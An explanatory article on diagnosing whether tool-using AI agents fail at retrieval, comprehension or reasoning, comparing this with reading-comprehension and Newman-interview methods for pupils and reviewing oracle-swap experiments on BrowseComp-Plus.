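# Finding where a tool-using AI agent went wrong: retrieval, comprehension or reasoning

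## What does it mean for an agent to fail at retrieval, comprehension or reasoning?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can call other software, such as a search engine, a company database or a command line, while it works on a request. Businesses and individuals use these agents to answer questions from collections of documents. When an agent gives a wrong answer, finding where in its run the error arose is called failure attribution. This is difficult because very different errors can produce the same wrong answer. The agent may never have found the document it needed, may have misread it, or may have read everything correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion.

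### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and gives the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user.

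During a run, the model gets new information about a case only from what the software puts in its prompt. The prompt has a maximum size, called the context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so a fact that reached the model early in a run may be missing later.

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list what each step of a trajectory contains: the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action that follows and the result that comes back. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, put this in symbols. If *q* is the question and τ, *a* and *o* are the reasoning, action and observation at each step, then at step *t* the model chooses its next reasoning and action from the history

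*h*ₜ = (*q*, τ₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, τₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

A mistake at step 2 stays in the agent's history at every later step. A run can also end without an answer because the agent reaches its step limit, overfills its context window or encounters a tool error.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the software searches once, puts the results in the prompt and asks the model to answer. If that search misses the right document, the model can't search again, whereas an agent can rephrase its query or follow a reference. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 4,097 questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. The models scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average when they could search as agents than when they worked from one retrieval.

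### One wrong answer, three possible errors

Suppose a customer asks a shop on 30 March whether she can still return headphones that arrived on 3 March. The shop's returns policy allows 30 days, but a later amendment reduces this to 21 days for electronics. Since 27 days have passed, she can't return them, but the shop's AI agent tells her she can.

If the agent never opened the amendment, it failed at retrieval, because information needed for the answer never reached the model. Its answer followed correctly from what it had, which was a limit of 30 days and a count of 27.

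The agent might instead open the amendment but think the 21 days applies to repairs, and so keep using the 30-day limit for returns. This is a comprehension failure because the information reached the model, but the model misunderstood it. Skimming past the relevant sentence would also be a comprehension failure.

In a reasoning failure, the agent extracts the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, it might correctly note that electronics have a 21-day limit, then count 17 days between 3 March and 30 March instead of 27.

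In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) classify errors in nearly the same way for agents that answer questions from scientific papers. A retrieval error means the agent did not reach the right paper. A perception error means it reached the right figure or table but misread a value or label, and a reasoning error means it read the evidence correctly but failed to derive the answer. *Fine-MFA* (2026) includes a clear example of misreading. In a reimbursement task, the agent found the right worksheet entry, which showed grade B, but described it as grade A.

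Other cases are harder to classify. In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents apply written rules to scenarios spread over many files. In one game scenario, a protective ward disappears after it first takes effect. The model Qwen3.8-Flash retrieved the rule but went on treating the ward as active, and the error carried through later events to a wrong answer after 57 steps. We can't tell from the final answer whether the model misread the rule or failed to work out its consequences.

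### What the final score leaves out

Most tests of agents record only whether the answer was right, so all three headphone runs would score zero. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) argues that in tests of research agents, a binary score cannot distinguish a model that missed a key concept from one that identified the concept but failed to apply it.

Average scores don't show the difference either. In Liu and Zhu's main test, the models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 69.2% and 68.6% of the same 830 questions correctly. But Kimi made slightly more than half of its errors after finding documents that could yield the answer, while DeepSeek made most of its errors without finding any such documents.

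A right answer can be misleading too. The shop's agent might never open the amendment and also miscount the days as 37. It would then compare 37 with the old limit of 30 and correctly tell the customer no. The two errors cancel out here, but they could produce a wrong answer for the next customer. Models can also be right without seeing the evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six models questions about a document collection without giving them the documents, and they still got 11.2% right on average, partly by chance on yes-or-no questions and partly from memory.

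### Finding the cause by supplying a correct input

If the score cannot identify the error, an intervention sometimes can. For each of the three headphone runs there is a piece of correct input that would put the answer right:

| What went wrong | What the agent compared | Correct input that repairs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It never opened the amendment | 27 days with a 30-day limit | The text of the amendment |
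| It took the 21 days to apply to repairs | 27 days with a 30-day limit | "Electronics have a 21-day return limit" |
| It miscounted the days | 17 days with a 21-day limit | "27 days have passed since delivery" |

The agent that miscounted had already read and understood the amendment, so supplying it again would not help. Nor would supplying the correct count help the agent that never found the amendment, because it had counted correctly.

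This way of assigning blame assumes that a stage caused the error if the answer would have been right had that stage gone right. Philosophers call this a counterfactual account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the account's popularity to David Lewis's work in 1973 and adds that decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple version of it.

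The simple test of correcting one stage and rerunning the agent can mislead, even in the shop example. If the first agent is told outright that electronics have a 21-day limit, it will also answer correctly, although it never misread anything. A late correction can make up for an earlier failure, so one has to look for the earliest stage whose correction is enough. The test can also find no cause when there are two errors. Suppose an agent misses the amendment and also counts 17 days instead of 27. With only the amendment supplied, it finds that 17 is less than 21 and says yes. With only the count corrected, it finds that 27 is less than 30 and again says yes. Finally, as Huo and colleagues point out, the same agent can behave differently on the same input, so one successful rerun may not be due to the correction.

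### Stages and steps

Retrieval, comprehension and reasoning are stages in the sense of kinds of work, not phases that each happen once, in order. A step is a single action and its result, and one step can involve several kinds of work.

The shop's agent might search the company site at step 1, open the returns policy at step 2, look up the delivery date at step 3 and answer at step 4. After each of the first three steps, it has to understand the result and reason about what to do next. An engineer therefore needs to know both where in the trajectory a failure arose and what kind of mistake it was. *Fine-MFA* gives each failure two labels, one for where the error arose and another for how. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also uses two scales, and notes that a reasoning failure may appear while the agent interprets the goal, makes a plan, adapts the plan or writes up the result.

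One kind of failure can cause another. Suppose the amendment's title appeared in the search results at step 1, but the agent decided it didn't need to open the amendment. This reasoning error would cause a retrieval failure, because the 21-day rule would never reach the model. Liu and Zhu describe a similar case. The question asked for a bird and gave clues about a state, including that it borders a region of a neighboring country. The state was Idaho, and the answer was the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to permit a foreign answer, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and made the remaining clues fit. After 38 searches it reported the Himalayan monal, an error that better search results about Uttarakhand would not have prevented.

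An error may have no visible effect until many steps later. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 whose effect appears only at step 50. Some researchers therefore look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction alone would have made the run succeed.

### Different authors, different labels

Researchers have not settled on common terms, and the same word can mean different things in different studies. Many authors merge comprehension and reasoning. Liu and Zhu, for instance, call a failure a "utilization gap" if the agent had found sufficient evidence and a "retrieval gap" if it had not. The misread amendment and the miscounted days would both be utilization gaps.

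*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) also merges the two, under the name "synthesis", but divides the search side more finely. Its "selection failure" covers pages that appeared in the search results but that the agent never opened. In one such run, three of the four pages with the needed evidence were in the results, but the agent opened parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque" instead of the correct Taj-ul-Masajid. Under this scheme, the unopened amendment is a selection failure if its title came up in the search and a retrieval failure if it did not. Search tools often return an excerpt along with the title, though. If the excerpt contained the 21-day rule, the information had reached the model, and the failure was one of comprehension.

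*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* uses "retrieval" for work a model does after it has the documents. The models in that study receive a set of documents rather than searching for them, and "retrieval loss" is the drop in score when a model has to extract the necessary concepts from relevant documents instead of getting them as a list. Under that usage, the agent that misread the amendment has a retrieval problem.

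The CIVI study uses "comprehension" in an unusual way. For each question an agent got wrong, Liu and colleagues turn search off and give the model the correct page. If the model is still wrong, they record a comprehension failure, which would include a model that understood the page but miscounted the days. If the model now answers correctly, and the original run had found the page, they record a "grounding failure". This would include an agent that misread the amendment in the middle of a long search but reads it correctly when given only the correct page.

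Yuan and colleagues use the category "rule selection" for agents that choose the wrong set of rules although the relevant evidence is available. This category accounts for 54.9% of the failures of GPT-6.1-Sol, the best-scoring model in their test. It would probably include an agent that read both the policy and the amendment and then applied the 30-day limit, whether the agent misunderstood which goods the amendment covers or understood this but wrongly concluded that the original policy takes precedence.

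All this makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. The CIVI study attributes 72.1% of errors to retrieval, including runs in which the agent never searched. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of failures to the agent never retrieving decisive evidence. The studies used different questions and agents, which may explain much of the gap, but they also sorted failures by different rules.

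### Why the distinction matters in practice

Each failure needs a different fix. If the shop's agent keeps missing the amendment, the shop can improve its search index or put the new limit on the policy page. If the agent finds the amendment but misreads it, clearer wording may help, as may a check that compares the answer with the passage behind it. If the agent miscounts the days, a date calculator is the obvious fix. Each of these fixes does little for the other two problems. A better search index, for example, doesn't help an agent that already has the right page open.

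Liu and colleagues similarly match repairs to failures, though they did not test the repairs. They suggest changing what triggers a search if the agent answers without searching, and improving the queries or indexing if it searches but misses the source. If the model has the source and still fails, they suggest stronger support for reasoning or handing the question to a person.

*SearchAuditor* suggests that more searching can fix only some of an agent's wrong answers. Among the eight agents in that study, those that searched least never found the decisive evidence in 29% to 33% of their failures, compared with 16% to 19% for those that searched most. But more than half of the heaviest searchers' failures came from mishandling candidate answers or neglecting conditions in the question, and further searches would have given them more material without correcting either mistake.

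## How do reading and mathematics tests find the step at which a pupil fails?

A child who gives wrong answers about a story may have been unable to read the words, or may have read every word without understanding the story. Both children can get the same score, but the first needs help with letters and sounds and the second with vocabulary and language. Reading researchers tell the two apart by reading a text aloud to the child. In mathematics, an interviewer takes the pupil through a problem one step at a time until the pupil goes wrong.

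### The simple view of reading

The reason for reading aloud comes from a model called the simple view of reading, which Gough and Tunmer (1986) proposed in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability*. They wrote it as an equation:

*R* = *D* × *C*

*R* is reading comprehension, the ability to understand a printed text. *D* is decoding, the ability to recognize printed words quickly and accurately. *C* is language comprehension, the ability to understand what the words mean once they are recognized, whether they were read or heard. Each ranges from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect skill).

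Gough and Tunmer multiply the two skills because neither is any use for reading without the other. Most five-year-olds understand their own language but can't read it, and an adult can learn to read Italian aloud without understanding it. In *Some Observations on a Simple View of Reading* (1996), Gough, Hoover and Peterson give the example of the poet John Milton, who wanted to reread the Greek and Latin classics as he was going blind. He taught his daughters to decode the two languages (*D*) so that they could read the books aloud to him, and he supplied the comprehension (*C*).

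Testing the model requires measuring each skill without the other. *The Simple View of Reading* (Hoover and Gough, 1990) used test results from bilingual children in Texas in their first four years of school. In the decoding test, the children read invented words aloud, from "hin" and "pame" up to "rhosmic". They couldn't have memorized these words, so they had to work them out from the letters. A large vocabulary didn't help, because the words had no meaning.

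To test language comprehension, an adult read the child a story. The child retold it and then answered questions about whatever the retelling had left out. The reading comprehension test was the same, except that the child read the story, which was a different one with the same structure so that the child wouldn't already know what happened. Hoover (2023), in *The simple view of reading and its broad types of reading difficulties*, stresses that the two tests have to match. If children define words in the listening test but answer questions about whole passages in the reading test, a gap between their scores may only reflect the difference between the tests.

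The equation allows for three kinds of poor reader. The first kind understands speech well but decodes badly, and includes people with dyslexia. Gough and Tunmer cite a study that tested dyslexic and ordinary readers of similar intelligence on 35 short invented words. Dyslexic sixth graders pronounced about 14 correctly on average, fewer than the 17.5 averaged by ordinary second graders. The second kind decodes well but understands little, and extreme cases are called hyperlexia. The third kind, which is the most common, is weak in both skills.

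Hyperlexia also shows how a listening test can rule out an explanation. In 1982, Jane Healy described 12 children who had learned to decode very early. They were 8.2 years old on average, but they understood text only as well as a typical child of 6.3 and speech only as well as one of 6.0. Healy suggested that learning to decode so early may get in the way of learning to understand text. Gough and Tunmer point out that the children read about as well as they listened, as the equation predicts when *D* is close to 1. Their difficulty was with language in general, so there was no extra difficulty with print for early decoding to explain.

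### Two pupils with the same score

Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, both score 0.45 on a reading test. Ana understands language well but decodes poorly, and the reverse is true of Ben. If someone reads the text to them, they don't have to decode it, so *D* is effectively 1 and each pupil's score equals their *C*.

| Pupil | Decoding | Language comprehension | Score when reading | Score when listening |
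|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Ana's score doubles and Ben's hardly changes. In general, the gain from listening is *C* − *D* × *C*, or *C* × (1 − *D*). It is large for a pupil who decodes poorly but would understand the text if she heard it.

The same arithmetic shows which skill to teach each pupil. Improving Ana's decoding by 0.1 would raise her reading score by 0.09, while improving her language comprehension by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.05. For Ben, the two figures are reversed.

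Actual tests compare a child with others of the same age or grade because, as Hoover notes, nobody can say what perfect understanding of a language would be. A teacher can still see whether a pupil does much better at listening than at reading, relative to classmates.

### Reading the test aloud

Some pupils hear the questions read aloud during the test. This is a common accommodation, a change in how a test is given that is meant to keep a disability from hiding the skill being tested. Klein (2026), in *Students Can Hear Questions Aloud When They Take Many Tests*, reports that the SAT, the ACT and many state exams in the United States now offer it.

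Higher scores alone don't show that an accommodation is fair, since it may make the test easier for everyone. Researchers look for a "differential boost" by giving the accommodation to students with and without disabilities and comparing the gains. Ideally, only students who lack the skill the accommodation makes up for would gain, but researchers usually test whether those students gain more than the others.

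*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) combined the results of 19 studies. When someone read the test aloud, students with disabilities scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on reading tests and 0.13 higher on mathematics tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the group would rise to about the 71st percentile in reading and the 55th in mathematics. Students without disabilities also gained, but by less in reading and only slightly in mathematics.

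The reading results therefore showed a differential boost, but not the ideal one. The simple view predicts this, because anyone whose decoding is imperfect gains something from listening. Ben, who decodes fairly well, still gains 0.05. The small gain in mathematics suggests that reading the questions was not the main obstacle for most of these students. But "students with disabilities" is a broad group that includes many who decode well, so the average can hide a large gain for a few.

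*Special Education Report Roundup* (Samuels, 2010) describes a study by Jennifer Randall and George Engelhard which concluded that reading a reading test aloud may be valid for younger students with disabilities but may give older ones an unfair advantage. Decoding is also part of what a school wants a reading test to measure, though it may be happy to remove it from a mathematics test. Ana's 0.9 is therefore a good measure of her language comprehension but not of how well she reads.

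### Are there really two separate skills?

One objection is that decoding and language comprehension overlap. Lonigan, Burgess and Schatschneider (2018), in *Examining the Simple View of Reading With Elementary School Children*, tested 757 children in grades 3 to 5. Together, the two skills accounted for almost all the variation in reading comprehension, but they predicted much of the same variation. This overlap may reflect a general ability with language or thinking. If so, it would be misleading to credit each skill with a separate share of the result.

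Defenders of the simple view reply that two skills can go together in most people and still be separate. In dyslexia and hyperlexia, one is much weaker than the other. Gough and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Peterson tested 135 naval reservists on passages about baseball and about personal computers. Those who could read aloud the words from one subject could generally do the same for the other (a correlation of 0.88). The correlation between subjects was much lower for understanding the passages by ear, at 0.40 before correction for measurement error and 0.62 after it. Reservists who knew more about baseball tended to understand the baseball passage better, but their knowledge had little to do with how well they decoded its words. These results are hard to explain if decoding and listening tests measure one general ability.

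The overlap also matters less for diagnosing one pupil than for explaining differences among hundreds. The listening test compares Ana with herself, and her score doubled regardless of whether children who decode well also tend to understand well.

A second dispute is over whether to multiply the two skills or add them. Hoover and Gough compared the product with a weighted sum. In first grade, the sum accounted for 72% of the variation in reading scores and the product for 71%. In third grade, the sum accounted for 78% and the product for 83%. The comparison favors the sum, because statisticians can choose its weights to fit the data, while weighting the skills does not change how well their product fits. Hoover reports that later studies have had mixed results on whether the product explains anything the sum does not. *Response to intervention for high school students* notes that Foorman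 and colleagues suggested considering a sum for the upper grades.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they usually rank pupils in the same order. Their results differ most for a child who has almost none of one skill. If *D* is 0 and *C* is 0.9, the product is 0 but the average is 0.45, which would mean that a child who can't decode a single word can read moderately well. Studies that leave out the weakest readers therefore have little chance of detecting a difference between the formulas.

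Hoover and Gough's sample included such children, so they grouped it by decoding skill. If reading skill were the sum of decoding and listening, better listening would help every group equally. The results fit a product instead. Among the first graders who decoded worst, better listeners read no better than the others, while among the best decoders, reading scores rose by 0.64 points for each extra point in listening.

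Either formula would distinguish Ana from Ben. If reading were the average of the two skills, listening would raise Ana's score by 0.25 and Ben's by 0.05. The formulas differ in how they compare Ana with a third pupil, Cara, who has 0.5 in both skills. Under the average, Cara gains 0.25 from listening, the same as Ana. Under the product, Cara still gains 0.25 but Ana gains 0.45, because Cara understands less of what she hears. A small gain can therefore mean either that the supplied skill was not the problem or that the other skill was weak too.

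### Poor readers who seem weak in neither skill

Duke and Cartwright (2021), in *The Science of Reading Progresses*, argue that some reading difficulties have causes other than weak decoding or language comprehension. Hoover discusses several studies that seem to support this. In one, Catts and colleagues identified 183 poor readers in second grade, 24 of whom scored too high on both skills to be classed as weak in either.

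Hoover answers that a child can read poorly with two passable skills, because reading ability is the product of the two. A child who scores 0.6 in each would score 0.36 in reading. This fits the 24 children fairly well, since 19 were below average in both skills, but not far enough below to count as weak. Hoover acknowledges that the explanation needs more testing, and measurement error could also account for some of these cases.

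The reply lends some support to Seidenberg's (2023) complaint, in *Decoding "The Simple View of Reading" III*, that the simple view is compatible with whatever researchers find. Gough and Tunmer had said that one person who could decode and understand speech but couldn't read would refute them. When researchers report children who seem close to this description, a defender can say that the children's skills were not quite good enough. To rule this out, researchers would have to specify in advance what level of each skill is enough.

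### What listening adds

The listening test also rests on the assumption that hearing a text removes the work of decoding and changes nothing else. Gough and colleagues list several other differences. A listener has to remember earlier sentences that a reader could go back to. But a speaker's stress and intonation help the listener see how a sentence fits together, while print has only punctuation and capitals for this.

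A listening test may therefore underestimate how well a pupil with a poor memory understands, and a tester who reads aloud in a lively way may raise the score. Gough and colleagues think these differences are minor compared with what reading and listening share: vocabulary, nearly all grammar and knowledge of the world. If listening adds no difficulty of its own, pupils who decode almost perfectly should have matching reading and listening scores. The scores of Healy's 12 children were close, at 6.3 and 6.0 years.

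### Newman's interview in mathematics

Hoover's definition of language comprehension in the simple view includes inferred as well as literal meaning, so a pupil who fails the listening test may have misunderstood a sentence or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the 1970s, the Australian educator Anne Newman developed an interview for written mathematics problems that divides this part of the work into smaller steps.

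The interviewer asks the pupil to rework a problem the pupil got wrong, this time in five steps. Suppose the problem is "A bag costs $12 after a $3 discount. What did it cost before?"

| Step | What the pupil does | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the problem aloud | Can't read "before" |
| Comprehension | Explains what it asks for | Thinks the $3 has yet to come off |
| Transformation | Says how to find the answer | Knows the earlier price is wanted but decides to subtract |
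| Process skills | Does the working aloud | Adds 12 and 3 and gets 14 |
| Encoding | Writes down the answer | Works out 15 but writes 51 |

A pupil who wrote $9 on the original test could have made any of the first three errors. The interview can show which.

Newman's rule is to record the first step at which the pupil fails. Stumbling over a word counts only if it keeps the pupil from going on to solve the problem. The rule makes sense because each step depends on the ones before it, so a pupil who has misunderstood the question will choose the right method only by luck. If the pupil solves the whole problem correctly during the interview, the interviewer attributes the original error to carelessness.

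In 1977 Newman reported on the errors of 124 low-achieving sixth graders. Reading accounted for 13% of the errors, comprehension for 22% and transformation for 12%. Nearly half of the errors therefore arose before the pupil calculated anything, so more practice in arithmetic would not have addressed them.

The rule affects these percentages. A pupil who misunderstands the question and also can't add counts only as a comprehension error, so the figures for the early steps include pupils who would also have failed at later ones. The interview also doesn't show whether the first breakdown was the only obstacle. To find out, the interviewer would have to explain the question and let the pupil carry on, which would make the interview the same kind of test as reading a story aloud.

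### From pupils to agents

The listening test carries over to AI agents quite directly. To test retrieval, an experimenter replaces the agent's search results with the right documents and sees whether the score recovers. Researchers call this an oracle swap. It is easier than testing a child in one respect, because the agent can answer the same question again with no memory of the earlier run, whereas a child remembers the first story and needs a second one.

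The differential boost is also worth using in tests of agents. If an agent does better when given the right documents, researchers should also give those documents, in the same form, to agents that had already found them. If those agents improve just as much, the help did something besides make up for a failed search. For example, it may have removed pages of irrelevant text.

The main difference is that a pupil is given the text, while an agent has to find it. Ana may struggle with the words, but she and Newman's pupils have the whole text in front of them. An agent's faulty reasoning can spoil its search, as it did for the agent that settled on India instead of Idaho. Giving that agent the right pages might well have corrected its answer, and someone who looked only at the score would have blamed the search rather than the reasoning.

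## How can one test whether retrieval caused the error?

A simple way to test whether retrieval caused an agent's errors is to compare which documents it found with whether it answered correctly. If it usually succeeds with the right documents and fails without them, retrieval is the likely cause. Researchers can then give the agent the right documents, or change its search method, and see how its score changes.

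### Comparing what the agent found with how it answered

This comparison requires a collection in which someone has already marked the useful documents. Nobody can do this for the live web, where pages change and any number of them might answer a question. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. For each question, the students marked an average of 6.1 documents as evidence, which supports some part of the question, and 2.9 of these as gold, which contain the final answer. The collection also includes many distractors, pages on similar topics that don't help.

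Liu and Zhu ran six agents on these questions. All six used the same search tool, which returned five excerpts per query, and they could also open a document in full. Liu and Zhu tell retrieval gaps from utilization gaps by whether the agent had found at least one gold document, and they divide each gap in two:

| What the agent found before answering wrongly | Type of error |
|---|---|
| No evidence documents | Retrieval gap, "directional" |
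| Evidence documents, but no gold ones | Retrieval gap, "last-hop" |
| Some of the gold documents | Utilization gap, "boundary" |
| All of the gold documents | Utilization gap, "true extraction" |

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors of five agents, and 48.0% of Kimi K2.6's. For every agent, more than half of these gaps were directional, meaning the agent had not come near the right topic.

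These shares depend on how one counts runs that end without an answer. Tongyi DeepResearch, another of the six agents, gave no answer in 38.0% of its runs, mostly because it filled its context window. Liu and Zhu count such runs as errors. Leaving them out lowers the share of retrieval gaps from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi. Most of the unfinished runs had therefore found no gold document, but these two agents had usually found one when they gave a wrong answer.

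A link between finding gold documents and answering correctly doesn't prove that one causes the other, because obscure clues may make both the search and the reasoning harder. To hold difficulty fixed, Liu and Zhu looked at the 366 questions on which some agents found a gold document and others did not. Agents answered these questions correctly 73.8% of the time when they found a gold document and 2.2% of the time when they didn't. The 2.2% suggests that agents rarely answered correctly from memory or from useful documents that the annotators had failed to mark.

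Agents that search well may also reason well, so part of this difference may still reflect the agents rather than the documents. Liu and Zhu ran a regression that compared agents on the same questions. Differences in gold recall (the share of gold documents an agent found) accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over the weakest, gpt-oss-120b.

Causation can also run the other way. An agent that works out or half remembers the answer can search for it by name, and will then find a gold document because gold documents contain the answer. In the bird question, an agent stuck on Uttarakhand might never see a gold document, and Liu and Zhu would then record its faulty reasoning as a retrieval gap. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes checking how far agents rely on memory by removing every evidence and gold document from the collection and counting the questions they still answer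 correctly.

### The search engine or the queries?

A retrieval gap can be due to a poor search engine or to poor queries. Liu and Zhu's six agents shared one search engine and one collection, so the same query would have brought each of them the same results. Yet gpt-oss-120b found 52.0% of the gold documents on average, while GLM 5.1 found 78.7%. This difference must come from the queries. GLM found more with fewer searches, making a median of 14 per question compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b also repeated a nearly identical query 5.0% of the time, which GLM almost never did.

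This argument explains why some agents find more than others, but to measure how much a better search engine would help all of them, one has to keep the agent the same and change the search engine. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares meanings. Switching to the neural model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and gpt-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%.

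Rewording a search query sometimes hardly helps. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked researchers which earlier papers had inspired their projects or could have. They tested whether search systems could find those papers from a description of the research question. When GPT-4.1 expanded the description, the share of those papers that appeared in the top 20 results rose from 0.40 to 0.44 for broad questions but fell from 0.42 to 0.37 for narrower ones. The inspiring papers were no more similar to the questions than related papers the researchers had rejected. A search engine that ranks papers by similarity therefore had little basis for ranking them higher, however the agent phrased the query.

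### How much evidence counts as enough?

Liu and Zhu record a utilization gap if the agent found at least one gold document, although it may have lacked information from the others. Cases where the agent found only some of the gold documents make up 43.2% of the utilization gaps of gpt-oss-120b and 28.6% of Kimi's. Counting these cases as retrieval gaps instead raises the proportion of Kimi's gaps that are retrieval gaps from 48.0% to 62.9%, and makes retrieval the main problem for all six agents.

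However, this stricter rule can overcount retrieval errors, because several gold documents may state the same fact. *CORE* (2026) tested agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus whose documents often repeat one another. The agents answered far more questions correctly than expected from their recall, because they needed only one document for each fact.

In other cases, even all the gold documents may not be enough. The later version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the title of a publication about food. The clues include that one of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another holds a PhD. The publication is the gold document, but the authors' web pages show that it is the right one. An agent that saw the publication in its results but didn't find those pages would have little reason to choose it.

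An agent can also find a document without seeing the part that contains the answer. Liu and Zhu count a document as found if it appears in the search results, which show the agent an excerpt of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of the questions, the answer wasn't in the first 512 tokens of any gold document. If an agent saw only those openings, the error was a retrieval failure because the answer never reached the model, but it counts as a utilization gap under Liu and Zhu's rule.

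Finally, some utilization gaps may be correct answers that the grader rejected. Liu and Zhu compared the spelling of each answer marked wrong with that of the correct one. For Kimi, 19.9% of the answers marked wrong were so similar that Liu and Zhu attribute the difference to formatting, such as capital letters or extra explanation. GLM and Qwen3.5 had nearly as many. But answers with similar spelling can differ in meaning. "1987" and "1978" have a similarity of 0.75 on their measure, well above the cutoff of 0.6 for a formatting error. A person would have to read these answers to know how many were right.

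### Giving the model the evidence

Giving the model the evidence documents in an oracle swap tests retrieval more directly. Chen and colleagues did this with two models in 2025. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, did it with three newer ones on the same 830 questions:

| Model | Correct with its own searches | Correct with the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, using BM25 | 14.58% | 93.49% |
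| gpt-4.1, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36% | 83.25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.89% | 90.36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.07% | 94.70% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55% | 93.86% |

The last four models also used Qwen3-Embedding-8B for their own searches. The two rows for gpt-4.1 show how much the result depends on the starting point. The model gains 79 points over its score with BM25, but switching to the better search engine alone accounts for 21 of them.

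Annotators reviewed the 6.51% of questions that gpt-4.1 still got wrong and confirmed that the supplied documents were enough to answer them, so these errors were utilization failures. Qwen3-32B trailed gpt-4.1 by 25 points when both searched for themselves with the better engine, but by only 10 points when both were given the evidence. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, so its low score came largely from not searching.

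A model might also know the answers already, which a closed-book run can check. *CORE* reports that Tongyi DeepResearch answered only 4.58% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly without the documents and 62.61% with a basic search tool. Better result ranking and context window management together added another 17.51 points.

Lu and colleagues also used the oracle swap to find out why translation hurts agents. They kept the questions in English but translated all the evidence for each question into one of 12 languages. When gpt-oss-120b did its own searching, its accuracy fell from 38.07% to 15.18%. With the evidence supplied, it fell from 94.70% to 85.28%. Failed searches can't explain this second drop, so translation must have made the documents harder to use as well as harder to find, unless the translations lost some of the facts.

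In some tasks, most of the shortfall remains even when a model is given the correct evidence. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026), models extracted statistical findings from research papers. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and incorrect material, averaged 0.29 when they relied on a trained search system and 0.52 when they received the correct paragraph. Some of the numbers the models missed may have been in tables, which the researchers had removed beforehand.

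Researchers can also do only part of the retrieval for the system. For questions about company finances, *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) proposes restricting the search first to the correct filing and then to the correct pages. If the score jumps after the first restriction, the system was searching the wrong filing. If it jumps only after the second, the system had the right filing but was searching the wrong pages.

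### What else does the swap change?

A clean oracle swap changes only the documents, but Liu and Zhu also changed the model. They gave the evidence for every question to GPT-4o, which answered 87.5% correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. As they acknowledge, the 28-point difference therefore combines the effects of better documents and a different model.

The results from Lu and colleagues suggest that changing the model that read the evidence affected the score. In Liu and Zhu's test, gpt-oss-120b scored 38.0%, and GPT-4o scored 87.5% when given the evidence, a difference of 49.5 points. Lu and colleagues gave the evidence to gpt-oss-120b, which improved by 56.6 points from almost the same starting score. It also answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o had, so other models could probably have answered some of the questions GPT-4o missed. However, the two studies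 used different models as graders, which may explain part of the difference.

Even with the same model, supplying the evidence does more than fix retrieval, because the model no longer has to plan searches, compare rival candidates or decide when to stop. In Liu and Zhu's test, search excerpts filled 66% to 85% of an agent's context and many were irrelevant, whereas every document in the oracle run bears on the question. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o only the gold documents, it scored 87.4%, almost the same as with all the evidence. It hardly needed the pages that confirm the other clues, presumably because there were no wrong candidates to rule out.

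A rough calculation suggests how much this help improves accuracy. In Liu and Zhu's test, gpt-oss-120b got 62.0% of the questions wrong, and at least 35.9% of these errors were utilization gaps, in which it had found a gold document but still failed. These gaps made up at least 22% of all questions. When Lu and colleagues supplied the evidence, the model failed on only 5.3% of questions. If its own searches went about equally well in both studies, at least 17 points of its gain came on questions for which it had already found a gold document. Some of those runs had missed other gold documents, but the same calculation still gives a gain of at least 7 points among the runs that had found all of them.

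One remedy is to keep the amount of material constant. In a test of how well models pick out inspiring papers, Kim and colleagues took the search engine's top 20 results and replaced unhelpful papers with inspiring ones that the search had missed. An experimenter could do the same with an agent's search results, leaving the other distractors in place.

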